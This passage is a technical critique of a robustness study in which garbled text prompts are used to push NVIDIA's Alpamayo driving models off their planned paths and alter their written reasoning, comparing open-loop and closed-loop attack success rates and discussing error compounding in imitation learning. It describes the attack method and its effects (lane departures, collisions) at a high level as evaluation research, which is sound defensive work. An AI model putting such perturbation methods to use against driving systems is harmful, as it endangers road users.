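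The study doesn't report how far apart clean drives end up, and other work provides only indirect evidence. On 100 clips with clean text, *FlashDrive* found that Alpamayo 1.5 strayed up to 35.2 metres from the human driver's position at the same moment, and up to 20.0 metres from the recorded path. These figures measure error against the human driver, not the spread between clean drives, but two clean drives by a policy that strays this far could easily differ by half a metre. NVIDIA also shows four different rollouts from one starting state, and the organisers of its 2026 driving challenge give the finalists extra runs to reduce variance.

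The simulator may not be the main source of variation. *Guarded Latent TransFuser with a Risk-Aware Decision Layer* (2026), which describes an entry to that challenge, reports that rerunning 1,198 scenes in AlpaSim reproduced every result. That entry used a different policy and a different set of scenes. If AlpaSim is equally repeatable with Alpamayo, the variation must come from the model's random sampling. Fixing the random seed would help less than in an open-loop test, because once the clean and perturbed cars separate, the model receives different images in each run and the same seed no longer gives the same output.

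A second clean drive of each clip, scored by the same rule as the attack, would show how many of the 36 and 24 successes to expect from chance. That would take 50 more rollouts per model.

### Two sets of figures for the reasoning

The paper's main text gives success rates for changing the meaning of the written reasoning of 48% to 62% for Alpamayo 1 and 40% to 44% for Alpamayo 1.5. An appendix table gives much higher rates at a window of four steps, which the paper describes as its default. The ranges below cover the four parts of the explanation and the overall score. "Longer reasoning" means at least 25% more tokens than on the clean drive, a much lower threshold than the doubling required in the open-loop test.

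| Steps in a row | Changed meaning, Alpamayo 1 | Changed meaning, Alpamayo 1.5 | Longer reasoning, Alpamayo 1 | Longer reasoning, Alpamayo 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98% | 90–92% | 44% | 38% |
| 4 | 78–90% | 76–82% | 8% | 20% |
| 6 | 74–86% | 58–66% | 4% | 12% |
| 8 | 60–78% | 54–56% | 0% | 10% |
| 11 | 48–58% | 40–52% | 0% | 4% |

No window length in the table reproduces the ranges in the main text, although the eleven-step figures come close. The main text may use a stricter threshold for how much the meaning has to change, but the paper doesn't say so. According to the main text, Alpamayo 1.5 is clearly more robust. But in the appendix, at four steps, the two models are nearly level, and Alpamayo 1.5 does slightly worse on naming the object that matters (82% against 78%). Until someone reconciles the two sets, the appendix figures are safer to quote, because at least their threshold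 and window are explicit.

The path results don't have this problem, since the text and the appendix agree on 72% and 48%.

The reasoning rates fall faster than the path rates as the window grows, probably because the model writes a new explanation at every step, while a displaced car has to drive back to its path. The 98% for a single step provides very little information, because a clip contains many steps and one unusual explanation anywhere in the drive is enough for the clip to count.

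Errors in the reasoning are also harder to define. The reference for position is the human driver, but the recordings contain no written reasoning to compare with. The paper describes the reference for each step as "aligned" in time but doesn't say where the reference for reasoning comes from. Once the two cars are in different places, different explanations may both be correct. For example, a car that has drifted toward the centre line should mention an oncoming vehicle that the clean car could ignore.

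Teymoorianfard and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning left Alpamayo 1.5 more prone to overlong reasoning, since its rate is 20%, compared with 8% for the other model. These rates represent ten clips and four, and the order reverses when a single overlong step is enough to count. The table shows more clearly that long explanations tend to last for more steps in Alpamayo 1.5. Neither model ever stopped producing reasoning altogether. This was already rare in the open-loop search, and the window rule would require several empty outputs in a row.

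### Incidents on clips that were already going wrong

Few of the successful attacks led to a crash that the clean drive avoided. Teymoorianfard and colleagues report about three to four additional collisions for Alpamayo 1, depending on whether they counted successful attacks on the path or on the reasoning. Even if four clips gained a collision and none lost one, chance alone would produce a split that lopsided, in either direction, one time in eight.

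The count also covers only the clips where the attack succeeded. For attacks on the path, this selects for cars that have strayed, much as the open-loop search selected for bad paths. Two sets of clean drives could also show extra collisions if the clips were selected in the same way. Counting incidents over all 50 clips would avoid this bias.

Alpamayo 1.5 left the road less often in some comparisons when its prompt was garbled, which Teymoorianfard and colleagues attribute to how often it leaves the road on clean text. Other studies also found high off-road rates for the clean model. *FlashDrive* reports that Alpamayo 1.5 left the road in 41% of its 100 clips and had a collision in 19%. *Early Readability of Trajectory Quality in Diffusion Driving Planners* (2026) ran 100 scenes three times each. The model left the road in 30% of runs with four cameras and 37% with one, and had collisions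 in 4% and 13%. The clean baseline thus varies by ten percentage points or more with the choice of clips, cameras and scoring rules, which is more than the three or four collisions (six to eight points) that the attack added in 50 clips.

If the clean car already leaves the road on a clip, a perturbation can only leave that incident in place or remove it. Suppose the clean car leaves the road on 20 of 50 clips, and a disturbance with no harmful tendency makes it drive each clip slightly differently. If each of the 20 bad clips has a 70% chance of going wrong again and each of the 30 good ones has a 20% chance of going wrong for the first time, the expected total is still 14 + 6 = 20, even though about twelve clips change outcome. Chance alone would often make the total three higher or three lower. Reporting how many clips gained an incident and how many lost one is therefore more informative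 than reporting the net change.

An early incident can also keep a later one from being recorded. Under AlpaSim's default scoring, as *Grounding What Shapes the Plan* describes it, the evaluation of a clip ends as soon as the car collides, leaves the road, or strays too far. If the unperturbed car runs off the road at second five, it never reaches the junction where it would have hit another car at second eight. A perturbation that keeps it on the road prevents the first incident, so the collision is recorded instead.

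Incidents also came earlier under perturbation. For Alpamayo 1, the average time of the first wrong-lane event fell from 6.3 to 5.7 seconds, and that of the first departure from the road fell from 7.4 to 6.1 seconds. The shifts were smaller for Alpamayo 1.5, from 6.1 to 5.6 seconds for wrong-lane events and from 5.9 to 5.4 seconds for road departures. Teymoorianfard and colleagues interpret this as the attack speeding up failures that would have happened anyway. That interpretation holds only if the clean and perturbed averages cover the same clips. If the perturbed average includes clips that were safe in the clean drive, a few new failures early in the drive would lower it even if no existing failure came earlier.

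To see how incidents develop, Teymoorianfard and colleagues also measured the excess deviation shortly before each one.

| Model and incident | Clips | Average excess path deviation | Average excess reasoning deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpamayo 1, collision | 4 | 0.67 | 0.39 |
| Alpamayo 1, wrong lane | 1 | 1.12 | 0.04 |
| Alpamayo 1, off-road | 6 | 0.03 | 0.51 |
| Alpamayo 1.5, wrong lane | 2 | −2.12 | 0.53 |
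| Alpamayo 1.5, off-road | 2 | −0.80 | −0.35 |

Teymoorianfard and colleagues warn against concluding from this that displaced cars cause Alpamayo 1's collisions and altered reasoning causes it to leave the road. Two results in the table support their caution. Before the two wrong-lane events of Alpamayo 1.5, the perturbed car was on average about two metres closer to the human driver's position than the clean car was. Before Alpamayo 1 left the road, its excess path deviation was almost zero, so on average the clean car had deviated about as far at the same moment.

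Even a large deviation before an incident would be weak evidence of cause. A garbled prompt might nudge the car early on, and the car's unusual position could then change both the later reasoning and the later path. In that case, the changed reasoning would be a result of the drift. Large deviations may also be common in stretches of driving that end safely, but the table includes none for comparison. A more direct test would restart the simulation a few seconds before the incident, from the perturbed car's position, and run it several times with clean text and several times with garbled text. If the car left the road equally often with both, the text in those last seconds wasn't the cause, although earlier garbling might still have put the car in that position.

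## Why the two success rates cannot be compared directly

In the open-loop test, Teymoorianfard and colleagues searched through up to 100 garbled prompts per recorded scene and moved Alpamayo 1's planned path on 33.6% of scenes. In the closed-loop simulator, random garbling without any search succeeded on 72% of clips. For Alpamayo 1.5, the rates were 11.5% and 48%. The open-loop rate is less than half the closed-loop rate for both models, even though they call the open-loop test a "capability upper bound".

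The search's success rate is an upper limit for fewer tries on the same recorded scenes, but a rollout tests different situations. The search tries many corruptions at one moment of a drive, while the rollout tries one corruption at each of many moments. If a clip contains a difficult merge, the simulated car has to drive through it, whereas a recorded sample may come from an easier part of the road. Neither test includes all the situations in the other, so neither success rate is an upper limit on the other.

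The two rates differ because the tests define success differently and give the policy different numbers of chances to fail. The gap is too large to be explained by small samples. For Alpamayo 1, the 95% intervals do not overlap, at about 27% to 40% in open loop and 58% to 83% in closed loop.

### One metre and half a metre

The open-loop test required an excess error of more than one metre, while the closed-loop test required only half a metre. With a one-metre threshold in the simulator, the closed-loop success rates fall to 58% for Alpamayo 1 and 34% for Alpamayo 1.5. This narrows the gap between the closed-loop and open-loop rates from about 38 percentage points to 24 for Alpamayo 1, and from about 37 to 23 for Alpamayo 1.5. The closed-loop rate for Alpamayo 1 doesn't drop to the open-loop figure until the threshold reaches about three metres, where it is 32%. At that threshold, the closed-loop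 rate for Alpamayo 1.5 is 20%, which is still above its open-loop figure.

The two tests would measure different distances even if their thresholds were equal. The open-loop error is averaged over a 6.4-second planned path, while the closed-loop error is the car's distance from the human driver's position at a given step. If a planned path veers steadily away from the correct one and ends two metres off, its average error is about one metre, which only just reaches the open-loop threshold. A car following that path would be half a metre off after 1.6 seconds and one metre off after 3.2 seconds.

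The average also depends heavily on the far end of the path. In *Alpamayo-R1*, a base model with 0.5 billion parameters had a min-ADE of 0.28 metres over three seconds and 1.00 metre over six. A corrupted plan can therefore fail the open-loop test because of its last few seconds, even though a later plan may replace them before the car drives them. The difference in distances doesn't always make the closed-loop rate higher.

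The open-loop and closed-loop errors also measure different things. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) notes that ADE measures prediction accuracy on recorded data, but only similarity to the human's behaviour once the policy is driving. A large closed-loop error therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the car did anything dangerous.

### The best of several paths

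The main text of the attack study describes the open-loop measure as ADE, but its appendix applies the one-metre threshold to min-ADE and doesn't state how many paths the model sampled. If it sampled several, min-ADE could miss much of the attack's effect, because it counts only the most accurate path and the car might follow a different one.

An evaluator can find the best path only by knowing where the human driver went. *Data-Efficient Adaptation of a Driving VLA to Class 8 Trucks* (2026) therefore calls its best-of-16 result an "oracle" measure and reports the error of a single sampled path separately. *WZPlanner* (2026), a paper on driving through roadworks, explains that min-ADE shows whether the set contains a good path but not whether the model would select it.

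With min-ADE, an attack counts as a success only if even the best sampled path is more than a metre worse than the clean reference. Suppose a garbled prompt gives each of six sampled paths an independent 50% chance of going badly wrong. All six would go wrong only 1.6% of the time, so the attack would nearly always count as a failure. But a car that followed one of the six at random would go wrong half the time.

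*GWMDriveVLA* (Fu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this kind of selection inflates driving models' scores on clean images. It used NAVSIM's 100-point score, which combines collisions, staying on the road, progress and comfort, rather than min-ADE. Picking the best of six paths using the ground truth added 0.90 to 1.34 points for three of the tested models. Changing the random seed moved the same models' averages by at most 0.12 to 0.18 points. The five best earlier models were only 0.83 points apart, so a model could climb the ranking through selection alone.

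In one of their scenes, the best and worst of six paths were never more than 0.46 metres apart. Two scored about 87, and the other four scored zero because they left the drivable area. Reporting only the best path would count the scene as a success even though four of the six failed. Min-ADE doesn't suddenly drop to zero like this, so the gains in points can't be converted into metres. But the scene also shows a limit of any distance threshold, because the average errors of the best and worst paths could differ by at most 0.46 metres, which is too little to count as a successful attack.

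Min-ADE hides more when the samples vary more. For AutoVLA, which Fu and colleagues ran with little randomness, picking the best of six samples added only 0.15 points. If Teymoorianfard and colleagues used Alpamayo 1's default of one path per query, min-ADE equals ADE and hides nothing. If they used six paths, as *Alpamayo-R1* does, the 33.6% understates how often the path a car would follow goes wrong. They would also need to say which explanation they scored, because *Latency Analysis and Optimization of Alpamayo 1 via Efficient Trajectory Generation* reports that the model writes a separate one for each path.

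### Many chances in one drive

A rollout has no search, but it draws a fresh corruption at every step. Let *p* be the chance that the corruption at one step causes a failure. If the *T* steps of a drive were independent and equally risky, the formula for a search on one scene would apply, with steps in place of tries. The chance of at least one failure would be

1 − (1 − *p*)^*T*

| Chance of failure per step | 20 steps | 50 steps | 200 steps |
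|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2% | 5% | 18% |
| 0.4% | 8% | 18% | 55% |
| 1% | 18% | 39% | 87% |
| 2% | 33% | 64% | 98% |

The attack study doesn't give the number of steps in a clip, but a 20-second clip would have 200 if the simulator called the model ten times a second. If all scenes are alike, the open-loop result implies a success chance of roughly 0.4% per try. At one try per step, that chance would produce a success rate of 55% over 200 steps without any search or feedback.

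Both scoring rules therefore count a success if something goes wrong at least once. The open-loop rule requires one bad output among 100 tries, and the closed-loop rule requires one bad stretch anywhere in the drive. Chouldechova and colleagues criticise the term "attack success rate" for this reason, since it suggests the share of attacks that succeed when it usually means the share of goals that at least one attack achieved. They cite a chatbot study that reported 89% for one attack, based on the best of 392 responses to each prompt, and 31% for another, based on a single response. With 392 tries, a 1% chance of success per response becomes a 98% chance of at least one success. They liken this to comparing two-year survival on one drug with three-year survival on another.

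For driving, the formula is only a rough guide, because the steps aren't independent. In the simulator, 76% of Alpamayo 1's clips had at least one step with an excess deviation above half a metre. If the 200 steps were independent and the clips identical, each step would have a 0.7% chance of such a deviation, and four in a row would occur in about one clip in two million. They occurred in 72% of clips. A car that is half a metre out of place at one step is usually still out of place at the next, so 200 steps provide far fewer than 200 separate chances. *MOVER* (2026), a paper on motion planning, similarly warns that treating its collision counts as independent overstates the evidence, partly because consecutive observations come from the same scene.

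The open-loop chance per try should not be used as *p* either, because it measures success over a whole planned path, while the car follows each path only until the next plan arrives. The path that ends two metres off moves the car only about three centimetres sideways by its first waypoint. One bad plan is rarely enough for a closed-loop success unless it makes the car do something hard to undo, such as brake sharply. Otherwise, several bad plans must push the car the same way, or the policy must fail to steer back.

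Without assuming independence, the chance that every step is safe changes from (1 − *p*)^*T* to the product (1 − *h*₁)(1 − *h*₂)…(1 − *h*_*T*), where *h*ₜ is the chance of failure at step *t* given no earlier failure. This product is exact for a given clip, but *h*ₜ depends on where earlier errors have put the car, and open-loop tests can't measure that. *T* can also vary between drives, and a drive that stops early has fewer steps in which to fail. *Should the Action Expert Train the VLM?* (2026), for example, describes an AlpaSim set-up that ends runs after safety events or once the car is four metres from the recorded path.

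### Clean drives that drift apart

Part of the 72% may have nothing to do with garbled text, because two clean drives of the same clip can also separate.

*VLG-Drive* (2026) shows that very small differences in a plan can change the score of a closed-loop drive. Its planner predicts a path directly instead of sampling one, so repeated runs should agree. But small differences in how the graphics processor carried out its calculations changed the first plan by a few centimetres, and the closed loop amplified the difference. Across reruns of 54 scenarios in the HUGSIM simulator on the same type of processor, the score of a single drive had a standard deviation of 12 points out of 100, while the average over the 54 scenarios moved by only 0.4 points.

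That average is stable because random differences in both directions cancel. They don't cancel in an attack success rate, because a clip where the perturbed car does worse by chance counts as a success, while one where it does better doesn't count against the attack. Suppose garbling has no effect, and the excess deviation at some step varies around zero with a standard deviation of one metre. Then 31% of clips would still be above half a metre and 16% above one metre, even though the average is zero. Scoring each drive by its worst stretch would usually raise these shares. *Grounding What Shapes the Plan* used one rollout for each of its 913 scenes, which is reasonable for an average but much less so for deciding whether an attack worked on a particular clip.

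Subtracting the average of several clean drives instead of a single one only partly reduces the noise in the comparison. If each drive varies independently with standard deviation σ, the difference between one perturbed drive and the average of *m* clean ones has standard deviation σ√(1 + 1/*m*). Going from one clean drive to ten reduces this from 1.41σ to 1.05σ, and most of the remaining variation comes from the perturbed drive.

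The distance between repeated clean drives depends on the simulator as well as the policy. *Beyond Infraction Scores* (2026) ran one CARLA scenario five times with the same traffic seed and got two different outcomes, with driving scores of 53.7 and 32.2. The runs matched exactly until a collision, after which the physics engine's results diverged. *Analyzing the Impact of Simulation Fidelity on the Evaluation of Autonomous Driving* (2026) found differences across 30 repeats of the same run, even without sensor noise, and traced them to variations in computing time and to the solver in the motion controller. In the simulator used for *Knocked Off Course* (2026), people walked differently depending on which episodes had run before, so clean and disturbed runs diverged before any disturbance was applied. Resetting the random number generators at the start of each episode fixed this.

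Chance can also inflate the open-loop rate, but there is no reason for the two effects to be equal, so they don't cancel out in a comparison of 33.6% with 72%.

### Comparisons that hold up

Comparing the two models within one test avoids most of these problems, because the scenes, the distance and the success rule stay the same. Alpamayo 1.5 did better than Alpamayo 1 both on the recorded scenes and in the simulator, which is fair evidence that it withstands this kind of garbling better. It is still unclear whether Alpamayo 1.5 also varies less on clean text.

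Success rates at different thresholds can also be compared within one test, because they describe the same drives or the same scenes. Success rates at different query budgets can be compared on the recorded scenes for the same reason.

The gap between two models' attack success rates doesn't carry over from one test to the other, because success rates bunch together as they approach 100%. In the table above, policies with a 2% and a 1% chance of failure per step have rates of 98% and 87% over 200 steps, even though the first is twice as likely to fail at each step. Alpamayo 1's attack success rate was 2.9 times that of Alpamayo 1.5 in open loop and 1.5 times in closed loop, but this drop doesn't by itself show that feedback erodes the newer model's advantage.

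No known conversion factor turns an open-loop success rate into a closed-loop one. Even on clean inputs, *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) found only a weak rank correlation between path error and driving score in CARLA (−0.36), which could easily be chance (*p* = 0.43). NAVSIM's score had a correlation of 0.90 across eight methods, but that result is about ranking models on clean inputs and doesn't show how often an attack succeeds.

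Showing that feedback doubles the success rate, or that random noise beats a search, would therefore require two tests that the study did not include. The first would apply single random corruptions to recorded scenes matched to the simulator clips, using a comparable distance. The second would run the search over whole rollouts on the same simulator clips.

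## How feedback amplifies or absorbs an error

After a garbled prompt moves a car a few centimetres off course, the policy may steer it back, leave it offset or let it drift further away. A short calculation covers all three cases and shows what an open-loop test can measure and what requires a rollout.

### From one step to the next

Suppose the same clip is run twice, once with clean text and once with garbled text. Let δ(*k*) be the distance between the two cars' states at step *k*, where a state includes position, speed and heading. Suppose also that a third car starts step *k* in the same state as the car given garbled text, but drives that step with clean text.

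The garbled car and the imaginary car start from the same place and differ only in their actions. Let ε(*k*) be the size of the difference between their actions, and let *L* be the farthest apart that one unit of difference can put the cars in one step. After the step, the cars are at most *L*·ε(*k*) apart.

The imaginary car and the clean car both drive with clean text but start δ(*k*) apart. Let α be the largest factor by which one step of clean driving can multiply such a gap. After the step, these two cars are at most α·δ(*k*) apart. Adding the two distances gives

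δ(*k*+1) ≤ α·δ(*k*) + *L*·ε(*k*)

If α is below 1, the policy steers back and closes part of the gap at every step. If α is 1, the gap can persist, and if α is above 1, the gap can grow even after the text is clean again. This assumes that the policy gives the same output for the same input, or that both runs use the same random draws.

An open-loop test with one random corruption per scene estimates ε, but only where the human driver went. It does not estimate α, because the recorded frames never show the road from a displaced car.

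Puthumanaillam, Dongre and colleagues (2026), in *Trajectory-Level Redirection Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models*, derive the same inequality for attacks on robots, with α = *L*ₛ + *L*·*L*\*. Here *L*ₛ is the largest factor by which a gap can grow in one step if both machines take the same action, and *L*\* is the most that the reference controller's action can change per unit of distance. This version is easier to calculate, but it ignores whether the controller steers to reduce the gap or widen it. For example, if a policy corrects a tenth of its sideways offset at every step, the true factor is 0.9. With *L*ₛ = 1, *L* = 1 and *L*\* = 0.1, the formula gives 1.1, the same as for a policy that increases its offset by a tenth at every step.

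In its appendix, *SegDiff* (2026), a paper on robot manipulation, uses a formula of this kind to argue that errors grow faster under constant replanning than under blind execution, where only *L*ₛ matters. Replanning adds a positive term to *L*ₛ, so under this formula it can never make errors grow more slowly. The comparison is therefore weak evidence about policies that correct their errors.

### Fifty small errors

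Applying the inequality repeatedly from δ(0) = 0 gives

δ(1) ≤ *L*·ε(0)

δ(2) ≤ α·*L*·ε(0) + *L*·ε(1)

and after *K* steps

δ(*K*) ≤ *L* · Σ α^(*K*−1−*k*) · ε(*k*)

where *k* runs from 0 to *K* − 1. Each error is multiplied by α once for every later step. Suppose garbled text adds a new error of 0.02 metres at each of 50 steps, always in the same direction, and the gap grows by as much as the inequality allows.

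| α | After 10 steps | After 25 steps | After 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.13 m | 0.19 m | 0.20 m |
| 1.0 | 0.20 m | 0.50 m | 1.00 m |
| 1.1 | 0.32 m | 1.97 m | 23.3 m |

With α = 0.9, the gap levels off at 0.2 metres, where the policy removes as much of it at each step as the garbling adds. The gap would never reach the half-metre threshold that Teymoorianfard and colleagues used in their simulator. With α = 1.1, it passes that threshold at step 14, and the first error alone grows to 2.1 metres by the end. The 23-metre figure is an upper limit, since a real car would have left the road long before.

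An open-loop test would give the same result for all three policies, because ε is the same. After ten steps in a simulator, the gaps still differ by less than 20 centimetres.

In practice, α also changes along the road, so the power of α becomes a product of the factors for each step. Ten steps at 1.1 multiply a gap by 2.6, and ten more at 0.9 bring it back to slightly below its original size. An error just before a difficult merge can therefore matter far more than the same error on an empty straight road.

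### A steady push and random errors

The inequality uses only the sizes of the errors, so it can't show them cancelling out. To include cancellation, let a car's sideways offset be positive on the left and negative on the right, and let each new error be independently 0.02 metres to the left or right with equal probability. With α = 1, the typical offset after 50 steps is 0.02 × √50, or about 0.14 metres. If every error were to the same side, the offset would be 1 metre.

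Cancellation also reduces the offset at the other values of α, but by a smaller factor. For α = 0.9, the typical offset is about 0.05 metres instead of 0.2, and for α = 1.1 it is about 5.1 metres instead of 23. In an unstable system, the earliest errors account for most of the offset, and there are too few of them to cancel well.

By this calculation, a persistent corruption can do several times as much damage as fresh noise, so the closed-loop results of Teymoorianfard and colleagues may understate the damage an unchanging error could do.

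Noise that is redrawn at each step can still push the policy steadily in one direction if its average effect isn't zero. For example, any garbling might make the policy a little more hesitant, whichever letters it changes. If random errors of 0.02 metres per step come with an average push of 0.005 metres, then with α = 1 the push contributes 0.25 metres after 50 steps and 1 metre after 200, while the random part contributes only 0.14 and 0.28 metres. An evaluator could look for such a push with little compute by trying many random corruptions on one recorded scene and averaging the displacements with their signs, because averaging only their sizes would hide it.

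### Theory of copied behaviour

Researchers in imitation learning, in which a policy learns to copy an expert's recorded actions, were studying this kind of growth long before VLA models. The error they study comes from imperfect training rather than garbled text, but it enters the loop in the same way. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the bound on how much worse the policy does than the expert grows with the square of the task's length.

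*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) restates the result. Suppose the policy picks a wrong action with probability ε in the situations the expert encounters, and each step costs between 0 and 1. Over *T* steps, the policy's total cost exceeds the expert's by at most *T*²ε. Roughly, a mistake can happen at any of the *T* steps, and after it the policy may face unfamiliar situations and incur the full cost at every remaining step. With ε = 0.1%, the limit is 2.5 over 50 steps and 40 over 200. The excess cost does grow quadratically in the worst case, so a drive four times as long can have sixteen times the excess cost.

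The extra cost grows only linearly with *T* if the expert could recover from any single mistake within a few steps. It is then at most *uT*ε, where *u* is the most that one wrong action can add if the expert takes over afterwards. But here ε is the error rate in the situations the policy itself reaches, which recordings of the expert don't show. Ross and colleagues therefore proposed DAgger, a training method that lets the policy drive, asks the expert for the right action in each situation it reaches, and adds the answers to the training data.

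The classical analysis counts an action as either right or wrong. This works for choosing a word or a chess move but not for a steering angle, which a learned policy almost never matches exactly. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, give an example in which a learner's average error shrinks as 1/*n* with *n* training examples, yet the probability ε of a mismatch stays at 1. The quadratic bound is then *T*², which is useless because the total cost can't exceed *T*.

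They then prove that continuous control can be much worse. Their main theorem makes these assumptions:

- The system's dynamics are smooth and deterministic, and the learner doesn't know them.
- The expert is also smooth and deterministic.
- The effects of a disturbance die away exponentially, both when the system runs without feedback and when the expert controls it.
- The learner sees only the expert's demonstrations and can't practise or ask questions.
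- The learned policy is smooth, looks only at the current state, and adds at most the same random noise everywhere.

Under these conditions, the error during execution on some problems is at least proportional to 1.05^*H* times the training error, up to a cap, where *H* is the number of steps. The factor is about 11 for 50 steps and 17,000 for 200. No training algorithm that produces such a policy can avoid this on every problem in the family.

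The proof uses two systems, each with an expert that stabilises it but would destabilise the other. The demonstrations don't show which system the learner is controlling. Sending no commands would be safe in both, but it wouldn't copy the expert. In terms of the recursion, α is below 1 in the long run for the expert and above 1 for the imitator, even though their actions are almost identical on the recorded states. In a simulation of one such system, sending no commands eventually gave smaller errors than any of the learned policies.

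This is a worst-case result and doesn't show that any particular driving policy behaves this way. Simchowitz and colleagues also find that plain copying works, with limited growth in error, if the demonstrations are varied enough to cover the states around the expert's usual path. But if disturbances grow when the system runs without feedback, and the learner has only ordinary demonstrations, exponential growth in error is unavoidable in the worst case for any kind of policy.

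### Executing actions in chunks

Many robot policies plan a "chunk" of actions and execute several of them blind before taking a new observation. Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025) prove in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* that this can restore stability. If disturbances die away without feedback and the chunks are long enough, the error during execution is at most a constant multiple of the training error, however long the task is.

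The idea is that each new plan may enlarge a gap, but the system's own dynamics shrink it while the chunk runs. For example, if a new plan can multiply the gap by 5 and each blind step then shrinks it by 10%, a chunk of 16 steps leaves the gap smaller than it was before the new plan. Planning 16 steps but executing only one before replanning would not have this effect.

Zhang and colleagues warn that chunking is "not a silver bullet", because it depends on disturbances dying out on their own. Robot arms often meet this condition because a fast low-level controller pulls the arm to each commanded position. By contrast, a car keeps turning if its steering wheel is held at a slightly wrong angle. A controller that follows waypoints corrects departures from the planned path, but if the waypoints are relative to the car's position, the path shifts with the car. For systems where disturbances grow,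 Zhang and colleagues recommend adding noise to some of the expert's actions during recording, so that the data include the expert's recoveries.

Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026) reach a related bound under different assumptions in *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* They assume that a gap of δ can change the policy's action by up to δ, and that a change in action can move the system by the same amount. If the policy replans at every step, the gap can double each time, growing by a factor of up to 2^*H* over *H* steps. With chunks of *k* steps, the original gap shifts each of the *k* actions by up to δ, so it grows by a factor of at most *k* + 1 per chunk, or (*k*+1)^(*H*/*k*) in total. Over 50 steps, chunks of ten reduce the worst-case factor from about 10¹⁵ to about 161,000.

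They also prove the same limit for a policy that picks a new action at every step but bases it on an observation from *k* steps earlier. The older observation contains less of the policy's own accumulated error. On 90 simulated tasks, these delayed policies succeeded 94.0% of the time, against 89.2% for chunking and 68.9% for ordinary single-step control. But on a difficult tool-hanging task, chunking succeeded 75.2% of the time, against 51.6% for delayed policies.

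Compounding error may not be the main reason chunking works. Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics*, argue that chunks mostly make up for a policy's short memory. A human demonstrator might pause before gripping an object, and a policy that sees only the last two frames can't tell how long it has paused. When they replaced the human demonstrations with those of a scripted expert that didn't need this memory, replanning at every step worked best on all four simulated tasks. Compounding error had a clear effect only with the smallest training set, 100 demonstrations, where executing four steps at a time was best. Policies with a longer memory also did best when they replanned at or near every step.

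In tests with garbled text, blind execution also lets one bad plan push the car for several steps in a row. Suppose the policy replans only every tenth step in the example with random errors and α = 1. The 50 errors then come in five blocks of ten, with the same sign within each block, and the typical offset rises from 0.14 to 0.45 metres. The policy also reads the garbled text five times instead of 50. A closed-loop result therefore depends on how long the car follows each plan, even when the policy and the noise stay the same.

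### One injected error on twelve robot tasks

All of these bounds rest on an assumed growth rate. In *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking* (October 2026), Goyal measured the rate on twelve simulated manipulation tasks, from lifting a block to opening a kitchen cabinet. At thousands of points in each task, Goyal added a small random error to one movement command. The error was about as large as the policy's typical prediction error.

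Goyal then let the disturbed robot continue under either blind execution or replanning. In blind execution, it carried out the remaining planned or recorded actions unchanged. In replanning, the policy received a new observation and chose a new action at every step. Goyal compared these runs with an undisturbed run that used the same random draws, so differences came from the injected error and not from the policy's own randomness. The replanning test covered ten tasks because the other two had no trained policy.

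For each starting point, Goyal fitted a straight line to the logarithm of the distance between the disturbed and undisturbed runs. The slope λ is the growth rate per step and corresponds to α = *e*^λ. If the direction was statistically clear, a point counted as unstable when the fitted distance at least doubled over the measurement window, and as stable when it at least halved. All other points counted as unresolved.

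The table gives the results for blind execution on four of the tasks, starting from points in recorded demonstrations.

| Task | Stable, 24 steps | Unresolved, 24 steps | Unstable, 24 steps | Stable, 8 steps | Unresolved, 8 steps | Unstable, 8 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lift | 0.0% | 78.9% | 21.1% | 0.0% | 30.3% | 69.7% |
| Tool hang | 1.4% | 67.4% | 31.3% | 1.2% | 33.2% | 65.6% |
| Coffee | 5.5% | 76.1% | 18.4% | 5.2% | 52.8% | 42.0% |
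| Open cabinet | 1.2% | 95.6% | 3.2% | 2.3% | 23.3% | 74.4% |

Over 24 steps, no more than 5.5% of points on any task were confidently stable. This weakens the assumption that a robot's dynamics reliably absorb small errors during a chunk. It doesn't show that errors usually grow rapidly, because most points were unresolved over the longer window.

Under replanning, the gap shrank even less often. Only 3 to 88 points per task counted as stable, while hundreds did not. Where an error grew under blind execution, replanning often slowed the growth enough to make the point unresolved, but it hardly ever made the error shrink. Goyal suggests that ordinary imitation training is the reason, since the policies trained specifically for these tasks had seen no deliberate disturbances or recoveries. The remedy would be to train on such recoveries explicitly.

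These results do not necessarily conflict with the finding of Zeng and colleagues that frequent replanning often works best, because a robot can succeed without returning to its original path. If a nudge makes it reach for a block from a slightly different angle, its path stays different from that of the undisturbed run, even though the robot picks up the block in both.

The measurements also involve one disturbed action followed by clean input, but garbled text can add a new error at every step. They come from robot arms, so the percentages don't transfer to cars.

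### How long to follow an error

The choice of window changed the results on every task. On the lift demonstrations, the unstable share was 21.1% over 24 steps and 69.7% over 8 steps for the same disturbed runs. The runs separated quickly during the first few steps, and then the separation levelled off. The 8-step window captures mostly the initial rise, while the 24-step window averages that rise with the flat part.

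A gap can move from "unstable" to "unresolved" without the robot recovering. Suppose the gap doubles over the first 8 steps and then stays at that size. Over 8 steps, it counts as unstable. Over 24 steps, the fitted line implies growth by a factor of only about 1.7, so it counts as unresolved even though it never shrank.

A short window is equally misleading when its growth rate is extrapolated. For plans made by the tool-hanging policy, the median λ over 8 steps was 0.113, or α = 1.12. That rate would multiply an error by 15 over 24 steps. When Goyal followed errors for 24 steps from points in the same policy's runs, the median rate implied a factor of only 1.7. The 23 metres in the earlier example assume that α = 1.1 holds for all 50 steps, and these measurements give good reason to doubt that a rate seen over the first 8 steps would last that long.

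An evaluator should therefore choose the window to suit the harm being tested. A few steps may be enough to see whether a nudge causes an immediate collision, but slow drift out of a lane needs a longer run. The evaluator should report the window's length in seconds as well as steps, because ten steps may last one second in one simulator and five seconds in another. Reporting the gap at several times is also better than relying on one fitted rate, and it needs no extra simulation because shorter windows can come from the same rollouts.

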